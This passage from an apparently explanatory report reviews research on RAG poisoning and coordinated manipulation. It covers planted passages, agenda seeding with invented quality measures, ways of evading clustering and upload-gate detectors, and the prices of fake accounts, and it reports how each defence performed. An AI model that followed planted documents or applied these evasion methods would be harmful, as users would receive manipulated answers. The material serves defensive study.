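Finding the copiers depends on identifying the wrong answers, which in turn depends on discounting the copiers. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two steps until the answers stop changing. Starting in the first round, they allow for copying, because a heavily copied error could otherwise win the first vote and make its copiers look accurate.

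They tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books, they compared the method's answers with the authors' names on the covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 71% |
| Discounting probable copiers | 83% |
| Also weighting shops by estimated accuracy | 87% |
| Also treating similar lists as partial agreement | 89% |

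Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, 508 were probably dependent, so copying was common among businesses that did not intend to deceive anyone.

Dong and colleagues also simulated falsifiers, sources that try to replace a true value with a false one, alongside 25 sources that did not. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another did not change any values. But six could change one if they shared only about half of their other entries, and four could if the source they mostly copied was accurate about everything else. Those four hid their copying by sharing few mistakes, which meant publishing a lot of correct information. Changing five values this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

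Applying this method to AI inputs requires sources with a track record and a way to match their claims. It should work fairly well for phone numbers, product specifications and other facts that fit in a table. With prose, a program would first have to extract the claims, which means reading the content. The method also has nothing to compare when a site has only one page.

For such sites, a developer could assume a high correlation until there is evidence against it. This would work much like the limit described earlier on unknown sites' combined weight.

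### Letting each passage vote once

Another approach is to limit how much any one passage can affect the answer, without finding out where it came from. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which does this in two steps. The model first answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, so that a planted passage can't influence how it reads the others. RobustRAG then combines the separate answers.

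For a multiple-choice question, the system combines the answers from each passage by majority vote. If nine honest passages produce six votes for Everest and three for K2, an attacker who controls a tenth passage can't change the winner, whatever that passage contains, because Everest leads by three. The answer is guaranteed whenever the lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

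Agreement is harder to detect in free text because answers that agree can be different strings, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final response from the common ones. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a name that only one planted passage mentions is dropped. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

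Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on sets of ten passages, one of them planted. It guaranteed a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26% to 38% of questions that required short written answers. An ordinary RAG system guaranteed none. In tests with two known kinds of attack, RobustRAG gave the planted answer at most 15% of the time, whereas some attacks on undefended systems succeeded more than 90% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

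The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and disappears when five of the ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that no system could do better from the passages alone, since even a person couldn't tell which side was right. They consider a small number of planted passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is reasonable for popular questions, but Pathak and Sharma's planted documents took all ten places, and a RobustRAG vote among them would be unanimous.

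Even one planted passage can influence the answer in a data void, where few honest sources address the question. RobustRAG ignores a passage if the model answers "I don't know" after reading it, and lowers the keyword threshold when few answers remain. If nine honest passages don't address the question and one planted passage does, the planted keywords pass the threshold.

Later defences also rely on honest passages being in the majority. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and favour higher-ranked documents in a tie. Their main theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be planted. With a perfect detector of contradictions, the limit rises to just under half. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a default test in which one of eight results is planted (20%, rounded down).

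Shen and colleagues treat search rank as evidence of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. Neither method checks whether sources share an origin, so six sources that repeat a mistaken press release in good faith would outvote four correct reports.

### An invented measure on two websites

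Voting also assumes that the sources are answering the same question. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can do better by changing how an agent judges the answers, which the paper calls agenda seeding.

The experiment used a closed test environment with 20 product categories and five invented products in each. One product was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third best. The attacker had three pages, each on a different new domain. One was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews about which product was best, but introduced an invented measure of quality that reviewers had supposedly overlooked. The other two pages reported that the attacker's product did very well on that measure.

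The team carried out 3,520 runs under various conditions. With no attack and no defence, the agents always recommended the best product. The table shows how often they recommended the attacker's product, using three language models:

| Three planted pages | 18 honest pages per category | 6 honest pages per category |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the product directly | 0% | 6% |
| Praise it and include an instruction to the AI | 5% | 1% |
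| Introduce the invented measure | 16% | 28% |

Direct praise failed because most sources contradicted it. No honest page contradicted the invented measure, because none mentioned it. The attackers had in effect created a data void inside a well-covered subject. The agents often filled this void themselves by searching for the measure and finding the attackers' other pages.

Luo and colleagues designed a defence called provenance tagging. When an agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system labels any pages first found through that search as having a single-source lineage. It tells the agent not to treat claims as decisive if only such pages support them. The reasoning is sound because a search for an invented term will return pages that use it, and their agreement doesn't show that the term matters.

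They compared this with a prompt that told the agent to verify claims across independent sources. These figures cover two of the three models:

| Defence | Attack succeeded, one buying guide | Attack succeeded, guides on two domains | Correct choice with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 6.9% | 86.2% |

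Tagging prevented 8 of 32 successful attacks in 160 runs and didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack, but it took effect in only 21.2% of the attacked runs. One likely reason is that the first, general searches often found several planted pages at once, so the measure no longer appeared to come from a single site.

In the two-domain version, the attacker replaced one of the supporting pages with a second buying guide on a different domain. Tagging then prevented only 2 of 30 otherwise successful attacks, which could easily be chance. The attacker still needed only three pages to get around the tags, and without any defence the change lowered the success rate by just 1.2 points.

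The verification prompt worked better against both versions, but mainly by making the agents reluctant to decide. They made no recommendation in 12.5% of the runs without an attack.

The honest pages were all written by one language model, the search engine was basic, and the agent was simpler than commercial ones, so the success rates may be quite different on the real web. Counting domains would still be a weak check, because one person can own more than one domain.

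Luo and colleagues call for stronger evidence of independence, such as links between publishers, page histories and the dates pages first appeared. All the planted pages were on new domains, so a system that treated new sites as one block with *r* at 0.9 would have counted the two guides as 1.1 sources. Nobody has tested that rule against agenda seeding, and an attacker could avoid it by buying older domains or posting on established sites.

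## Can clustering of embeddings pick out planted documents?

An attacker can use older domains to hide who published a set of planted pages, but the pages still have to come up for the same question and support the same answer. This tends to put them close together in embedding space, so a defender can look for unusually tight clusters. Detectors that do this catch most attacks that aren't designed to evade them. They also remove legitimate documents that resemble one another, and they do much worse when an attacker plants only one document or spreads several out in embedding space.

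### How content-blind is an embedding?

The encoder, the model that computes embeddings, has to process the whole text. The detector then uses only the resulting positions and the distances between them, without evaluating any claim, so it would treat fifty similar documents in favour of a vaccine the same way as fifty against it.

Closeness between embeddings mostly shows that documents share a subject, so two documents that contradict each other can still have similar embeddings. In a test of CoordGuard, the detector described in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, researchers planted three passages per question, each supporting a different wrong answer. CoordGuard still found a tight group for 94.4% of the questions, because all the planted passages mentioned the question's subject.

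An attacker can influence embeddings more directly than timestamps, because the uploader writes the text that determines the embedding, while the platform records the upload time. Pathak and Sharma used software to search for strings of words whose embeddings would be close to that of a chosen question. The strings were gibberish, but they would have entered the top ten results for 92% of the target questions. However, a hidden instruction can't make an encoder approve a document, as it might with a language model, because an encoder only outputs numbers.

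The defender also needs access to the text. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service couldn't compute embeddings on its servers, so the method would count as content-dependent under Pfefferkorn's definition.

### Copies are easy to find

The simplest defence is to look for near-duplicates. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested how well this works when an attacker rewords each copy. For each question, a language model wrote six passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. Lee and Kim compared these groups with groups of six nearly identical passages.

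They tried two kinds of filter. One measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across the two combined. The other measured cosine similarity between embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

| Filter | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic wrongly flagged |
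|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word-overlap filter detected nothing because Lee and Kim rejected passages that shared too many words when they built the groups, but any attacker with a language model could do the same. Embeddings did much better, and 85.8% detection with 1.8% false positives looks like a reasonable compromise.

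The detection rates are for groups of six passages, but the false-positive rates are for pairs. A group of six contains 15 pairs. If a filter flagged a group whenever any pair was too similar, and the pairs were independent, a 1.8% false-positive rate for pairs would mean wrongly flagging about 24% of honest groups.

Rewording also made the attack more effective. Lee and Kim gave a language model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer, and two were other search results. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of the questions when the planted passages were copies and to 22.8% when they were reworded.

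The copies still cut the model's accuracy to 16.4%, slightly below the 19.2% with the reworded passages. The model mostly declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's. Rewording therefore doesn't help an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer, but it greatly helps one who wants the model to repeat a particular claim.

The experiment guaranteed the attacker six of the ten places, which is also more than RobustRAG's voting could withstand. When the reworded passages had to compete for places in a normal search, five language models gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of questions.

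### TrustRAG splits the results in two

A defender can also look for groups among the documents retrieved for a question, instead of comparing them in pairs. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm places two centre points among the embeddings, then assigns each document to the nearer point and moves each point to the middle of its documents. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

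K-means always returns two groups, even when nobody has planted anything. TrustRAG therefore also checks how many words the documents in a suspicious group share in the same order, and keeps the group if they share few. With this check, the filter kept 85% of documents when none were planted, compared with 53% without it.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google searches. The system retrieved five documents per question. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns show how often a small Llama model gave the attacker's answer.

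| Documents planted per question | F1 of the filter | Honest documents kept | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 85% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.03 | 86% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 89% | 93% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 92% | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 92% | 98% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.98 | – | 98% | 6% |

The filter works well against two or more planted documents but almost never detects a single one, because there is no other planted document close to it. Zhou and colleagues intentionally leave single documents to a second stage, in which a language model reads the documents and compares them with information from its training. This stage reduced the attack's success rate with one planted document from 50% to 9%. But it isn't content-blind, and it probably wouldn't help in a data void, where the model has little information to compare the documents with.

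Even when there was no attack, the first stage removed 15% of honest documents on Natural Questions and 29% on MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches.

### How much depends on the test?

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested ten defences on the same documents and found that TrustRAG's error rate depends heavily on the subject. Its first stage wrongly removed 1.4% of honest documents from a medical collection, about 15% from a general one and a legal one, and 66.5% from a financial one, perhaps because financial reports resemble one another more. The tests used only 40 questions per collection, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the range is wide. A developer would have to measure the error rate on their own documents before using the filter.

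The filter caught nearly all the planted documents in all four collections. However, when the researchers lengthened the planted medical documents with shuffled, meaningless text, its miss rate on them rose from 0% to 82.7%. The padding made the documents less alike, but it also made them read like gibberish, so a perplexity filter caught every one. The perplexity filter failed when the padding was ordinary prose.

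Kumar and Sahaym also found a flaw in how researchers test such defences. The software for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted document. A program that only checked whether a document contained the question word for word caught all of these documents in the general collection, with 2.5% false positives. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, the program missed 88% of the planted documents, although the search still retrieved 93% of them. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 7%.

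Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted documents that contained the question. Twelve didn't give a false-positive rate for the threshold they recommended. A high detection rate from such a study is weak evidence of how the defence would perform in use.

### Honest documents also form groups

Later detectors use more information than TrustRAG's two groups. CoordGuard, for example, works as follows:

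1. It measures how similar each pair of retrieved passages is, and multiplies this by the similarity to the question of whichever passage is less relevant.
2. It links pairs whose result is unusually high compared with the other pairs for that question.
3. It scores each linked group by how tight, relevant and large it is, and removes the group with the highest score.

The second version of the detector removes the group only if its score is also high compared with scores from honest searches.

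The researchers planted three passages per question, and the model received five passages for each question. They counted only the questions for which at least one planted passage reached the model.

| Defence | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| CoordGuard, always removes the top group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
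| CoordGuard, removes only groups with a high score | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The aggressive version prevented most attacks but lost over 40% of the correct answers when there was no attack. It removed passages for about 90% of ordinary questions. The cautious version did about as well as TrustRAG's first stage.

Most of the lost answers came from questions where all the useful evidence was in one tight cluster. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard made the answer worse, it had deleted the only passages that contained the answer. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* notes that the geometry of embeddings can be used to check whether passages are coordinated, but not whether they are true.

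Looking for tight groups worked far better than looking for unusual documents. CoordGuard, which looks for tight groups, removed every planted passage in 73% of attacks. A filter that removed the most isolated passages did so in 17%, and one that removed the least relevant passages did so in 8%.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller loss of accuracy with a similar method. Its detector retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates, and removes only groups of three or more. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the planted documents fell into one group. With no attack, the system answered 90% of questions correctly.

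When the researchers then added reworded versions of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents and accuracy fell to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this problem because the near-duplicate filter had already removed them. Many news sites similarly reword the same agency report, so the detector may do worst on the subjects that honest publishers have covered most.

Attackers can also try to keep their documents from forming a group. In one test, the attacker generated 15 candidate documents per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less concentrated. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted documents, and the attacker's answer appeared for 23% of the questions, compared with 77% with no defence. The detector helped, but it failed far more often than against an attacker who took no precautions. The attacker needed feedback from the detector,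 which an outsider might not be able to get.

Attackers can also make detection less effective by planting fewer documents. When CoordGuard kept the question and the honest passages fixed, its detector cut the attack success rate from 57.8% to 8.1% with three planted passages, but only from 48.4% to 21.3% with one. TeleTwin's comparison of meaning similarly had difficulty singling out quiet campaigns.

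### A gate that checks each upload

All these detectors run only after somebody asks a question. A defender might prefer to stop planted documents when they are submitted for admission. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, designed a gate that does this for hubs, which are documents that many unrelated questions retrieve. An attacker who creates a hub can influence many answers with one document.

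The gate keeps 5,571 test queries, called sentinels. For each new document, it counts how many sentinels would return the document in their top ten results. An ordinary document appears for very few of them. The gate holds back any document that appears for roughly four or more sentinels (about 0.07%). The researchers chose this limit so that the gate would hold back about 1% of ordinary documents.

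Pathak and Sharma's detector caught all the planted hubs in the main tests and added only about 3% to the time needed to store a document. It also blocked 86% of the honest documents that act as natural hubs, and they suggest using provenance to decide which of these to admit. They explicitly excluded attacks that target a single question.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, published two months later, Pathak and Sharma showed that such attacks defeat the gate. A document written for one question doesn't need to appear for any other, so it can look ordinary. The attack is easiest on unusual questions, which have few sentinels nearby. The gate admitted a document placed exactly on the target question for 60.9% of unusual questions and 38.4% of typical ones. For the remaining questions, shifting the document slightly was usually enough to get it admitted, and it stayed almost as close to the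 question.

Several ordinary-looking documents can then fill the top results. The planted documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the target question, and a document needed only about 0.68 to enter the top ten, so ten planted documents took all ten places.

The language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions. The claim was a meaningless code, "ZQX-77341", presented as the correct answer. This made success easy to measure, since the code would never appear by chance. But a model might treat a plausible false claim differently, especially if it already knew the answer, so the 88% figure may not apply to real misinformation.

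### Checking uploads as a batch

Pathak and Sharma added a check that compares new documents with one another to find batches of very similar ones. It caught every attack in which the planted documents were close together. An attacker could avoid the check by spreading the documents out while keeping each one close enough to the question.

The researchers then added a second check, for documents that appear in the results of the same sentinels. Together, the two checks reduced the attacker's share from ten places to about 4.5, which is still enough to influence an answer. Tightening the limits until the checks stopped 10% of honest batches didn't reduce that share further. In a collection of general web documents, the attacker kept 7.8 places.

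Batches are also harder to detect in large stores, which divide their documents among many servers. If each server checks only its own uploads, an attacker's ten documents may land on ten different servers, and no server will have a batch to detect. The defender would have to combine the upload records from all the servers.

### What positions can't reveal

Pathak and Sharma also proved a limit on every detector that uses only the embeddings of a batch of uploads and the sentinels. For any such detector:

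recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(attack, honest)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if attack batches and honest batches are distributed identically, and 1 if they never look alike.

Suppose a detector can see only whether a batch is tight, medium or loose:

| Appearance of the batch | Honest batches | Attack batches |
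|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% |
| Loose | 60% | 30% |

A detector that flags tight batches has a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a gap of 20 points. If it also flags medium batches, recall rises to 70% and the false-positive rate to 40%, a gap of 30 points. No other rule has a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.3.

The proof follows from the definition of total variation distance. Any detector divides all possible batches into those it flags and those it passes. Recall is the probability that it flags an attack batch, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest one. The total variation distance is the largest possible gap between these two probabilities over all choices of which batches to flag, so no detector can exceed it. A detector that makes some decisions at random is an average of fixed rules, so it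 has the same limit.

A defender who can accept only a few false alarms may do much worse than the limit. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula in this example allows a recall of up to 31%, but the best possible detector would achieve only 3%, by flagging one in ten of the tight batches.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't determine how far apart attack and honest batches are for real documents. If they are far apart, a detector can still be nearly perfect. The attacker will try to bring the batches closer together by choosing how widely to spread the planted documents, and only measurements can show how well this works.

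### Are the honest uploads realistic?

To estimate the difference, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches. It used every signal they could compute from the positions, including how tight each batch was, what shape it had and how close it was to the sentinels. They compared the attack with two kinds of honest batch:

| Honest batches | AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
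|---|---|
| Real documents in their natural positions, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Real batches moved to positions like those the attack uses | 0.46 |

The classifier succeeded in the first comparison because the attack and honest batches were in different places in embedding space, not because they had different shapes. When the honest batches were moved to the same kind of place as the attacks, it had no remaining signal to separate them. On a stream that included both kinds of honest batch, with the overall false-positive rate set to 1%, it caught 4.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

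The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the second kind of batch, which Pathak and Sharma constructed by moving the embeddings of real documents about one topic. No documents with the moved embeddings existed, and the real niche topics they tested were all easy to tell apart from the attack.

A reasonable argument for the construction is that the sentinels included the centre of every topic already in the store, so each of those topics had at least one sentinel nearby. A completely new topic might not have one. If a hospital uploads the first forty papers on a newly discovered disease, they could land in a gap between sentinels, as the attack's documents do.

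But this is a guess about where new topics would fall. A better test would remove all the documents and questions on certain topics, build the gate without them, then upload those documents as if they were new. Pathak and Sharma report no such test. If the real uploads were easy to separate from attacks, a store's operator could send the few batches that fall in the gaps to a human reviewer.

The classifier's failure also can't prove that the distance is close to zero, because a classifier's performance gives only a lower bound on the distance and this one may have missed a difference. The researchers' claim that no filter at upload can stop the attack is stronger than this evidence supports. It also goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover filters that look at who uploaded the documents, when they arrived or what they say.

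Their result is still a good reason not to rely on embedding positions alone at upload. The attack defeated every check they built, and the two combined checks also failed with all five encoders they tried.

### Waiting to see who asks

Pathak and Sharma's retrieval-time detector combines a document's age with data on which questions retrieve it. It measures what share of a question's top ten results arrived recently, and how many different questions retrieve the same group of new documents.

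Suppose somebody uploads ten documents about a crop disease. If the documents are genuine, farmers' questions about symptoms, treatment and prices will probably retrieve some of them. If an attacker wrote all ten for one question about a particular pesticide, few other questions will retrieve them. The detector flags a question's search results when a new group of documents dominates them and hardly any other question retrieves that group.

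The researchers tested this with attacks on 300 questions and 300 honest uploads of new material. The detector caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate and flagged none of the 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved honest new documents. But the attackers did not try to evade it, for instance by adding documents slowly or sending fake questions. Pathak and Sharma list two other ways to evade detection. An attacker could target a popular question, so that many people's questions would retrieve the planted documents, although honest documents would probably still take up some of the results. Or the attacker could spread the documents over several questions, so that no group of documents appeared to serve only one question.

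Slow planting and fake questions can also corrupt the record of normal behaviour that the detector relies on. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) found this in a related setting, where a company monitors questions to its model for signs that somebody is copying it. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, detection fell sharply for every detector the researchers built. They recommend keeping a frozen copy of older data for comparison. They also tell companies to expect about twice as many false alarms as the threshold implies, such as 2% instead of 1%.

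An honest upload can also attract few questions. The learned society that uploads forty papers on a neglected disease may wait months before anyone asks about it. The results for that first question would then all come from a group that nobody had retrieved before, and the detector would flag the papers if they still counted as recent. A planted group in a data void would look the same, because few people ask about its subject either.

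## What does it cost an attacker to evade several signals at once?

An attacker can avoid each of the signals described so far, but only by giving up something, such as speed, money or part of the attack's effect. A defender who checks several signals hopes that these losses will add up to more than the attack is worth. The size of some of these losses is only a guess, but researchers have measured the price of fake accounts.

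### The price of an account

Most large platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers with banks of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of these fees for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

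Paying for a phone verification doesn't always get an attacker an account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts at the first supplier would spend almost five times the listed price per account. Cheap virtual numbers often carry metadata that platforms recognise, while a number from a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's.

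Accounts also get banned. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake engagement on seven platforms. They report that €252 paid for about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 accounts, although their summary gives the same sum for a separate test with adverts. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. TikTok had removed 4% and VKontakte 96%. Sellers had also slowed, delivering 76.5% of orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% a year earlier.

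Account removals matter most to an attacker who wants accounts with some history. If platforms removed half of the attacker's accounts every five weeks, about one in eight would last 15 weeks, so the attacker would need about 410 new accounts to end up with 50 aged ones. These would cost $107 at the American price, or about $510 if only 21% of paid attempts worked. Labour, devices and internet connections would cost extra, but the expense alone is unlikely to stop anyone who expects to gain much from an attack.

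### What each evasion gives up

Here are the main signals, with the best available evidence on the cost of avoiding each one:

| Signal | What the attacker gives up | Evidence on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts and synchronised posts | Speed | Spreading posts over six hours reduced a synchrony detector to guessing |
| The same accounts appearing together | Documents per identity | A new account for each document, at roughly $0.10 to $1 per verification on most platforms |
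| New accounts | Time, and accounts lost on the way | Platforms removed half of one large set within five weeks |
| New domains | Time, or money for an older domain | Expired domains behind 0.01% of an image dataset would have cost $60 a year; good prices for aged news domains are lacking |
| Few links from trusted sites | Money or effort for real links | No measured price |
| Shared mistakes | Freedom to lie, since the sources must publish mostly accurate information | In a simulation, changing five values took more than 700 sources |
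| Tight clusters of embeddings | Strength of effect | After spreading its documents out, an attack still succeeded on only 23% of questions, compared with 77% with no defence |
| New documents that only one question retrieves | Time, or the cost of fake questions | No measured price |

Avoiding one signal can make another harder to avoid. An attacker who uses each account only once leaves no pairs for a lockstep detector to link, but those accounts have no track record, so a reputation rule can give them little weight. The attacker can age the accounts to build a track record, but the activity this requires gives a detector more to compare.

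These conflicts are a better reason to combine signals than the dollar prices. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of evading all the signals in the table at once.

### Why four signals should halve the threshold

Combining signals should also make faint coordination easier to detect, and Iannucci and colleagues calculated by how much. In their scoring, a coordinating pair of accounts averages μ on each signal, while an independent pair averages 0 with a variance of 1.

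1. Add up the scores from *M* signals. Coordinating pairs now average *M*μ. Independent pairs still average 0, but their variance is *M*.
2. Divide by √*M*, which brings the variance back to 1. The average for coordinating pairs becomes √*M* × μ.

The combined score therefore behaves like a single signal that is √*M* times as strong, which lowers every detection threshold by a factor of √*M*. With 50 colluding accounts among 10,000, using four signals instead of one halves the strength each signal must have for the fast spectral test to work, from 2.04 to 1.02.

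This assumes that the signals are equally strong and independent, and that every coordinating pair leaves evidence in all of them. If a pair leaves evidence in only *s* of the *M* signals and the rest are noise, the combined strength is *s*μ/√*M*. When only one of four signals is useful, adding the other three cuts its strength in half. The combination is better than a single good signal only if *s* is greater than √*M*, so with four signals, at least three must be useful.

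### A smaller gain on real campaigns

The 26 information operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied fell well short of these assumptions, under which seven types of action should have lowered the thresholds by a factor of 2.6. In a typical operation, pairs of accounts that shared anything did so in an average of only 1.34 of the seven types. Different members also took part in different types of action, so the combined score averaged the strongest evidence with much weaker evidence.

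Combining the types of action put 18 to 23 of the 26 operations, depending on the null model, in the zone where a fast test should work. Each of those operations was already in that zone for at least one type on its own, but the combination was still useful because a defender wouldn't know in advance which type to examine.

Identifying the operation's members was harder in the combined data. Under the null model that gave the best results, one search method had a median F1 of 0.69 on the single action types where detection should be easy. On the combined data, its median F1 fell to 0.39 or 0.19, depending on how the researchers added up the scores. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because in the combined data the method had to find nearly the whole operation in a larger population. Still, the spectral method's median precision on the combined data was only between 4% and 22%.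 Combining the data also adds up coincidences between honest accounts, and the densest groups were mostly honest accounts.

Combining signals has worked better when they catch different kinds of behaviour. Guo and colleagues combined their evidence of distorted ratings with a score for accounts that repeatedly review the same products. In a test that mixed two forms of coordination, the better signal alone had an AUC of 0.750, and a simple combination of the two reached 0.874.

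Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017), in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, used a more practical measure of the benefit, the number of accounts an attacker needs. They planted 200 fake ratings on each of 200 products in data from a beer review site, and spread those ratings across more and more accounts. Using only the links between accounts and products, their detector stayed accurate up to about 1,600 fake accounts. When they added timing and star ratings, it stayed accurate up to about 6,000. If each account cost ten cents to verify, the attacker's minimum cost would rise from about $160 to $600. However, the simulated fraudsters posted in surges and gave high ratings, which made them detectable from the added data.

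### How much can camouflage buy?

Fake accounts can also try to look normal by reviewing popular products that have nothing to do with the attack. For Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, the aim was a detector that this camouflage could not weaken, even if fraudsters knew exactly how it worked. It operates on a network of users and the products they review:

1. It gives each link between a user and a product a weight, which is lower for popular products.
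2. It scores a group of users and products by adding up the weights of the links inside the group and dividing by the number of members.
3. It starts with the whole network and removes members one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring group it encountered.

Fraudsters camouflage fake accounts by linking them to honest products outside the fraudulent group. This doesn't lower the group's score, because the links inside the group and their weights stay the same. The weights depend only on each product's popularity. If they depended on each user's activity, fraudsters could lower the score by posting more reviews.

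Hooi and colleagues also proved that the returned group always has at least half the highest possible score. No fraudulent group can therefore score more than twice as much as the one returned. For *m* fake accounts and *n* products, this caps the number of fake links at:

2(*m* + *n*) × *g* × log(*m*/λ + *c*)

Here *g* is the score of the returned group, λ is the minimum share of each product's links that are fake, and *c* is a small constant, set to 5 in the experiments. The logarithm comes from the weights. A product can have at most *m* fake links, and since these are at least a share λ of its links, it has at most *m*/λ links in total. Each fake link therefore weighs at least 1/log(*m*/λ + *c*).

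On TripAdvisor data, with λ at 0.5, the cap for 50 fake accounts and 100 to 1,000 products was less than 2% of the possible links. That averages less than one fake review per product, which would hardly help a hotel.

However, the guarantee only limits how dense a fraudulent group can be, and the group that the program returns may be honest. In a large Twitter network, the program returned 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them. In a blind check, 57% of the sampled followers looked fraudulent or no longer had active accounts, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users. This is strong evidence of fraud in the group, but over 40% of the sampled followers showed no such sign.

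Small attacks can also stay well under the cap. Suppose a defender applies this method to a document store, treating uploaders as users and questions as products. Ten accounts that each plant one document for the same question form a group with ten links and 11 members, which scores 0.91 before weighting. Five honest volunteers who each wrote about the same five questions score higher, at 2.5.

Liu and colleagues proved a comparable limit on speed. Suppose that interest in an ordinary item rises at a rate *S*₁ and declines at a rate *S*₂. To add *N* posts without a steeper rise or fall, an attacker needs at least this much time, where Δ*t* is the length of the intervals in which the detector counts posts:

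√[2*N*Δ*t*(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*S*₁*S*₂)]

If the detector counts posts by the hour and the normal count rises or falls by two from one hour to the next, an attacker who builds up and tapers off at that rate needs 20 hours to make 200 posts and 40 hours to make 800. Four times as many posts take only twice as long, so this limit does little to hinder a patient attacker.

### Reputation has to start somewhere

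Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which reputation scores can resist Sybils. According to Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, they showed that every symmetric score is theoretically vulnerable. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of connections, so that swapping the participants' names doesn't change it.

An attacker can create one Sybil for every honest participant and copy all the links between the honest participants. The copy then has exactly the same shape as the real network, so a symmetric score must give the copy of the most trusted participant the same reputation as the original.

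To resist this attack, a score must treat some participants differently from the start. Basic PageRank is symmetric, while TrustRank isn't, because it starts from sites that a person has checked. The score must also stop trust from growing with the number of fakes. One approach lets trust flow outward from a trusted participant through links of limited capacity, so the Sybils behind one link have to share whatever trust comes through it. The attacker's cost then depends on the price of real links rather than the price of fake accounts.

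A retrieval system that counts every domain equally has no such starting point. Adding more signals won't fix this if they all depend only on patterns an attacker can copy.

### When the honest hospitals looked more alike

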